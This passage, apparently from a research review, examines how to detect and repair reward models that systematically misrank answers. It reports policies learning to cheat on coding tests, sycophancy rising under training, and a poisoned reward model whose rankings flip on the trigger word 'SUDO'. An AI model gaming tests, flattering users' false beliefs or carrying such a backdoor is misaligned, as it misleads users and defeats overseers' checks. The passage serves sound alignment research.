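A judge that shares the reward model's fault causes the opposite problem. Wang and colleagues' search drops any feature the judge favors, so people never review it. This risk is realistic because reward models and judges often start from similar language models and learn from similar preferences. The three commercial judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested chose flattering answers far more often than people did, and also differed sharply from people on length and vagueness. A search using one of these judges could easily miss a reward model's preference for vague answers.

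If people checked only the search's final list, they would remove false alarms but not recover these missed biases. A developer should therefore also ask people to compare responses with and without some features that the reward model strongly favours and the judge approves of. If people choose the version with the feature only 30% of the time, about 50 pairs are enough to distinguish that from an even split.

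Other differences between real answers can outweigh even a feature that people clearly dislike. To test for an inverted slice, the developer therefore has to collect the policy's own answers to prompts on the topic, ask people to compare them, and measure how often the reward model agrees with their choices. Rewritten pairs can give a different result. Hahm and colleagues found four reward models that gave lower average scores to answers containing the keyword "AI" in a paired test, but higher average scores to answers with the planted bias when scoring a biased policy's outputs for best-of-N.

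A reward model's preference for something as rare as triple spacing may never affect a policy, because reinforcement learning can reinforce the preference only after the policy happens to write a triple-spaced answer during training. If training did reach the tilted policy, a bonus of 2.37 points would multiply the odds of a triple-spaced answer, relative to the same answer with normal spacing, by about 11 when β is 1 and by about 20 billion when β is 0.1.

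## Can an inverted slice be repaired?

The obvious repair is to reverse the reward model's scores on the slice. If the model ranks only 30% of the pairs there correctly, replacing every score r with −r raises its accuracy to 70% without retraining. But this requires a detector that can recognise the slice during training, when there are no human labels, and the inversion has to be fairly uniform across everything the detector flags.

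### Negating the reward

Suppose the detector flags all 100 pairs on the slice and also 100 ordinary pairs, which the model ranks with 90% accuracy. Negation raises accuracy from 30% to 70% on the slice but lowers it from 90% to 10% on the ordinary pairs, so accuracy on all the flagged pairs drops from 60% to 40%. Negation helps only when accuracy on the flagged pairs is below 50%, which in this example requires more than two thirds of them to belong to the slice.

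A more cautious developer could withhold the reward by giving all answers to a flagged prompt the same score. Every pair of those answers then counts as a tie, so accuracy on flagged prompts is 50% regardless of which prompts the detector flags.

| Flagged pairs | Leave the reward alone | Withhold it | Negate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the slice | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| The slice and as many ordinary pairs | 60% | 50% | 40% |

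The detector should flag prompts rather than individual answers, because negating the score of only one answer makes the ranking depend on an arbitrary constant. Suppose two answers to the same prompt score 7 and 5. Negating only the first score gives −7 and 5, so the second answer ranks higher. Subtracting 100 from both original scores would not change their ranking, but negating the first would then give 93 and −95, so the first answer would rank higher.

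Some inversions are also impossible to detect without the labels. In the RM-Bench results, the Skywork model ranked 28.4% of mathematics pairs correctly when the wrong answer was more elaborate and 87.6% when the right answer was more elaborate. During training, a detector can identify the more elaborate answer, but not whether it is right. If both kinds of pair are equally common, the model's overall accuracy is 58%, and negating its scores would lower that to 42%.

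Negating the learned reward would also make the policy worse on a slice where accuracy is below 50% but the learned and true rewards have a positive covariance, even though it would raise accuracy there.

### Retraining on better examples

If a shortcut caused the inversion, the developer can train the reward model on examples where the shortcut fails. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with counterfactual data augmentation. They took pairs from Skywork's training data in which neither answer had a given fault, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add the fault to the rejected answer. They left the chosen answer and the preference label unchanged. They then fine-tuned reward models on these pairs and ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena. This method needs no new human labels, because adding a fault to the worse answer shouldn't make it the better one.

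Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on the original RewardBench stayed about the same. The results varied by feature:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 points |
| Structure (lists) | +4.7 points |

Disagreement on vagueness and jargon had been above 50%, and these reductions probably brought both below it. The increases for sycophancy and lists occurred because training against these features overcorrected. The reward models had not favoured either feature more often than people did. A developer therefore has to find out what people prefer before creating the examples. To repair a single topic, a developer could reasonably create them only from prompts on that topic, but the researchers did not test this. They also did not train a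 policy with the repaired models.

If bad labels caused the inversion, the developer can try to find and delete them. *SAFER* does this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a model's activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers kept 32 features that GPT-4o rated as highly relevant to safety and used them to score each training pair by how much more the chosen answer resembled safe behaviour than the rejected one. They then deleted the lowest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models.

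Deleting 4% of the pairs raised the RewardBench safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 94.9 to 96.5 for a 3-billion-parameter one. Deleting 4% at random instead gave 93.0 and 94.3. Scores for ordinary chat rose slightly. These models were already accurate on safety, so the experiment doesn't show that deletion can reverse an inversion. Deletion also can't help much if most of the labels on a topic are wrong, because few correct ones would remain.

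### Editing the reward model's activations

Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. To find the direction that represents hedging, they averaged the model's final activations for answers beginning "I'm not entirely sure", did the same for direct answers, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p. They then removed that direction from the activations h of every answer:

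h′ = h − α(p·h)p,

where α is the strength of the correction, usually 1.

When the score is w·h, as in the Skywork models described earlier, the corrected score is w·h − α(p·h)(w·p), which is equivalent to using the same new weights for every input. The correction can therefore remove a general preference, but it can't easily reverse a preference on one topic without changing it on others.

The correction worked for hedging, length and, in three of five reward models, the position of an answer in a list. Before it, all five models favoured confident wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. Afterwards, each model favoured direct answers on questions it could answer correctly and hedged answers on questions it got wrong. Removing the hedging direction left average accuracy on RewardBench 2 at 70.1%, while removing the length direction lowered it to 69.3%.

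The right correction strength depends on the model. A related test measured the correlation between a reward model's preference for stated confidence and whether the answers were correct. Full-strength correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another.

The method failed for sycophancy. The researchers selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. Depending on the model, the wrong suggestion was favoured 24% to 63% of the time. Two of the five models favoured it more than half the time, so they are inverted on these questions. Whenever removing the agreement direction reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, it also reduced agreement with correct ones or had other drawbacks.

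Sparse autoencoders allow more selective edits. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* tests two such edits. Feature steering suppresses the features that become unusually active on inputs known to reverse the ranking. Residual correction leaves the reward model unchanged and adds an adjustment to its score. The adjustment is trained to restore the right order on reversed pairs and stay near zero on normal ones.

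The most relevant test was on the deliberately poisoned reward model, which reverses its ranking when the prompt contains the trigger word "SUDO". The test used pairs that the model ranked correctly without the trigger and wrongly with it.

| Correction | Triggered pairs restored (harmlessness data) | Triggered pairs restored (truthfulness data) | Normal pairs still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature steering | 95.1% | 95.5% | 94% to 96% |
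| Residual correction | 21.3% | 91.5% | 98% to 99.5% |

This is good evidence that an edit can repair an inversion with a distinctive cause. Inversions with diffuse causes were harder to repair. In one test, GPT-4o reversed a Llama-based Skywork model's rankings by paraphrasing harmlessness answers. Steering restored 29.5% of those rankings, and residual correction restored 20.5%. Steering also lowered the model's RewardBench 2 score from 87.0 to 81.4, while residual correction left it at 87.1. Both methods learn from examples of the inversion, so they can't repair one that nobody has found.

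### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. Their Theorem 6 gives the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the base policy's agreeing answers, and m₀ the same average over its correcting answers. Under the tilt, training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by m₁/m₀, while the penalty multiplies them by exp(−λ/β). The two effects cancel when

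λ = β ln(m₁/m₀).

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, no penalty is needed. The resulting policy is the closest in KL divergence to the one that ordinary training would produce, among all policies that agree with the false belief no more often than the base policy does.

The penalty needed depends on how strongly the developer optimises. Suppose half of the agreeing answers score 2 and half score 0, while every correcting answer scores 1. Both kinds of answer average 1, so extremely weak optimisation would need almost no penalty. Stronger optimisation, meaning a lower β, favours the agreeing answers that score 2, so the penalty rises from 0.43 at β = 1 to 0.83 at β = 0.25.

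The penalty only keeps agreement at its original rate, so if the base policy endorsed a misconception 40% of the time, the corrected policy would too. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also take a lot of compute, so a single penalty covers all prompts with false beliefs. This keeps average agreement from rising, but agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

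The linear correction failed because it also removed useful agreement. The penalty avoids this by applying only to false beliefs, but the developer has to know which beliefs are false and which answers endorse them. Shapira and colleagues warn that any agreement detector will make mistakes and that a policy may learn to exploit those mistakes. They did not test the penalty themselves, but they cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

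### Withholding reward from suspicious answers

Another approach leaves the reward model unchanged and reduces the reward when an answer looks like an exploit. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train two models against each other. The Hacker is a language model that looks for answers with undeservedly high rewards. The Auditor is a small network that reads the reward model's activations and estimates the probability A that an answer is genuine. The researchers then train a new policy on

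gated reward = r × A^γ,

where γ, usually 2 or 3, controls how severe the gating is.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The ensemble column refers to PPO with the average score of several reward models.

| Measure | Before training | Ordinary PPO | Ensemble | Gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 49.8% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness | 44.8 | 79.2 | 66.9 | 78.6 |
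| Cheating on coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 40.6% | 18.4% |
| Coding problems solved | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.5% | 38.4% |

Gating kept nearly all the benefit of training and prevented most of the harm, although the Auditor misclassified 4% to 9% of each kind of answer. Gating also did better than retraining the reward model on the Hacker's answers, which left sycophancy at 43.1% and cheating at 32.3%.

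The formula works only with positive rewards. If a suspicious answer scores −4 and A is 0.1, gating with γ = 2 raises its reward to −0.04. A developer whose reward model gives negative scores would have to shift them above zero first.

For an inverted slice, the bigger problem is the source of the Auditor's examples of genuine answers. Beigi and colleagues used the preferred answers in the training data, after checking them against a trusted measure for each task. If the labels on a topic are backwards and no such measure exists, the Auditor will learn to classify the wrong answers as genuine. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that faults in the preference data may need other methods. An Auditor can also miss unfamiliar exploits. Auditors trained on sycophancy detected length exploits fairly well and vice versa, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77, but transfer to or from cheating on code was weak,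 at 0.55 to 0.62.

### Spending a costly check where errors pay most

If a trustworthy check is impractical to run on every answer, the developer has to decide which answers to check and what to do with the errors found. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied both questions with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

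The experiments compare withholding reward with reversing it. Suppose 16 programs attempt a problem, 4 pass by cheating and the other 12 fail. A pass earns 3.5 and a failure 0.5, so the average is 1.25. The cheating programs score 2.25 above the average, so training reinforces them. If the check catches all four and the developer gives them 0.5, every program has the same reward and the policy learns nothing from the group. If the developer instead gives them −2.5, which is as far below 0.5 as 3.5 is above it, they score 2.25 below the new average, and training discourages cheating as strongly as it would have reinforced it.

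In one test, Qwen3-4B initially cheated in about a quarter of its attempts. At each step, the researchers checked the eight groups with the fewest passes. When caught cheats received a reward of 0.5, the model cheated 46% of the time in the last ten steps, but cheating fell to 0.04% when the reward was −2.5.

The choice of which groups to check also mattered. After GRPO's usual scaling, a cheating program gets a boost of 3.75 if it is the only one of 16 to pass, but 0.56 if 12 pass. The researchers therefore checked groups with few passes first, with a limit of a third of all passing programs. This nearly eliminated cheating in all three runs. Checking groups in random order used almost twice as many checks and left cheating at 36% to 52%, compared with 53% without any checks. A limit of 10% was too low even with the better order, leaving cheating at 40% and 45% in two runs.

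The weak reward in these experiments was a set of coding tests, not a learned reward model. Li and colleagues assume that every correct program passes these tests, so only passing programs need checking. That assumption would not hold on an inverted slice of a learned reward model, where good answers tend to score low. Checking only high-scoring answers would push the policy away from overrated bad answers but never find the underrated good ones, so some low-scoring answers should be checked too. Li and colleagues also treat the check itself as reliable. If it missed certain kinds of error, training would push the policy toward making them.

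### Why an ensemble may not notice

A developer can use an ensemble of reward models to flag unreliable scores, by distrusting any score on which the models disagree. This works when the models make different mistakes. Each model's error has a part that all the models share and a part of its own. Averaging the scores of n models divides the variance of their individual errors by n, if those errors are independent, but leaves the shared error unchanged. Disagreement measures only the individual errors, so it can't reveal an inversion that all the models share.

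Suppose five reward models are trained on data from the same raters, who prefer flattery on some topic. The models might score a flattering answer 1.0 to 1.2 points above an honest one. The average gap would be 1.1 points in the wrong direction, and because the gaps are so similar, a penalty for disagreement between the models would hardly affect the score.

The ensemble that Beigi and colleagues tested reduced sycophancy and cheating, but by much less than gating did, and it lowered helpfulness by 12 points. They also tested a method that finds answers on which reward models disagree and retrains on them, which left sycophancy at 47.6%. They attribute this method's weakness to biases that the reward models share from learning on the same data. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the data.

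An ensemble is more likely to reveal an inversion if its members differ in whatever caused it. Comparing a reward model built from Llama with one built from Gemma could expose a preference inherited from a base model. Comparing one trained on ordinary users' choices with one trained on experts' choices could expose a mistake that only the ordinary users make. But the disagreement would not show which model is right.

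### Does the problem move elsewhere?

The most serious objection to all these repairs is that removing one fault can make a policy exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a length penalty in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a leading Skywork reward model, subtracting λ points for every 100 tokens. They did four runs at each of three values of λ (0, 4 and 8).

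| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for correct answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended and didn't change accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so a developer who checked only those two measures would have thought the repair had worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change in confidence and the drop in trivia accuracy. The researchers conclude that optimisation shifted from length to confidence. Some of the accuracy may have been lost simply because shorter answers leave less room for reasoning and caveats.

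The covariance formula explains how such a shift can happen. Suppose the learned reward is length plus confidence. Under weak optimisation, confidence changes by about

[Cov(confidence, length) + Var(confidence)] / β.

If longer answers tend to hedge, the covariance is negative. Suppose it is −1 and the variance is 1. The two cancel, so confidence doesn't change. If a repair removes length from the reward, only the variance remains and confidence rises by 1/β. If length and confidence were instead unrelated under the base policy, the same repair would not affect confidence.

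No test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish these cases, because they differ in the base policy. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four cases that differ only in the base policy. The reward model, repair and test data are the same, so every benchmark gives the same result in all four, even one that uses the true reward of each test answer. After training, the repair succeeds cleanly in one case. In another it succeeds but increases a different unwanted feature, in a third it replaces one bias with another without any gain, and in the last it removes something useful and makes the policy worse.

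They also prove that a developer can tell the outcomes apart by measuring the true reward and the other unwanted features in policies trained before and after the repair. This follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes, but it shows what evidence a claim of repair requires. They reviewed 30 published repairs and found none with all of this evidence. Twelve had reports of better policies but too few measurements of other features, and 13 had no measurement of the effect on a policy's true reward. The other five made the policy worse in at least one setting.

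Two of those five failures came from the researchers' own best-of-N tests. One repair adjusted scores for length and cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across the pooled answers to all prompts. Within prompts, however, all four newer reward models ended up favouring shorter answers, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their original bias for or against length. The other repair, Fein and colleagues' linear correction, improved results for four of five reward models and worsened them for one.

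Tests of some of these repairs address part of the objection. When Fein and colleagues used their length correction to choose the best of 64 answers, average accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Beigi and colleagues found that an Auditor trained only on sycophancy also cut answer length from 347 to 178 tokens and cheating on code from 61% to 48%, the opposite of what we would expect from substitution. The re-rendered robot reward of Luo and colleagues also worked about as well as ground truth. But none of these tests measured whether the policy became overconfident, and counterfactual data augmentation and the sparse-autoencoder corrections have not had a comparable test with a trained policy.

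Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a repaired reward model with best-of-N or a short training run on at least two different base policies. Developers should report the true reward, length, confidence and sycophancy, and how much the repair changed the size of the scores. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling β, so a repair can seem to reduce a bias just by weakening optimisation. For an inverted slice, developers should measure these separately on the slice and on neighbouring topics, where a detector is most likely to flag prompts by mistake.
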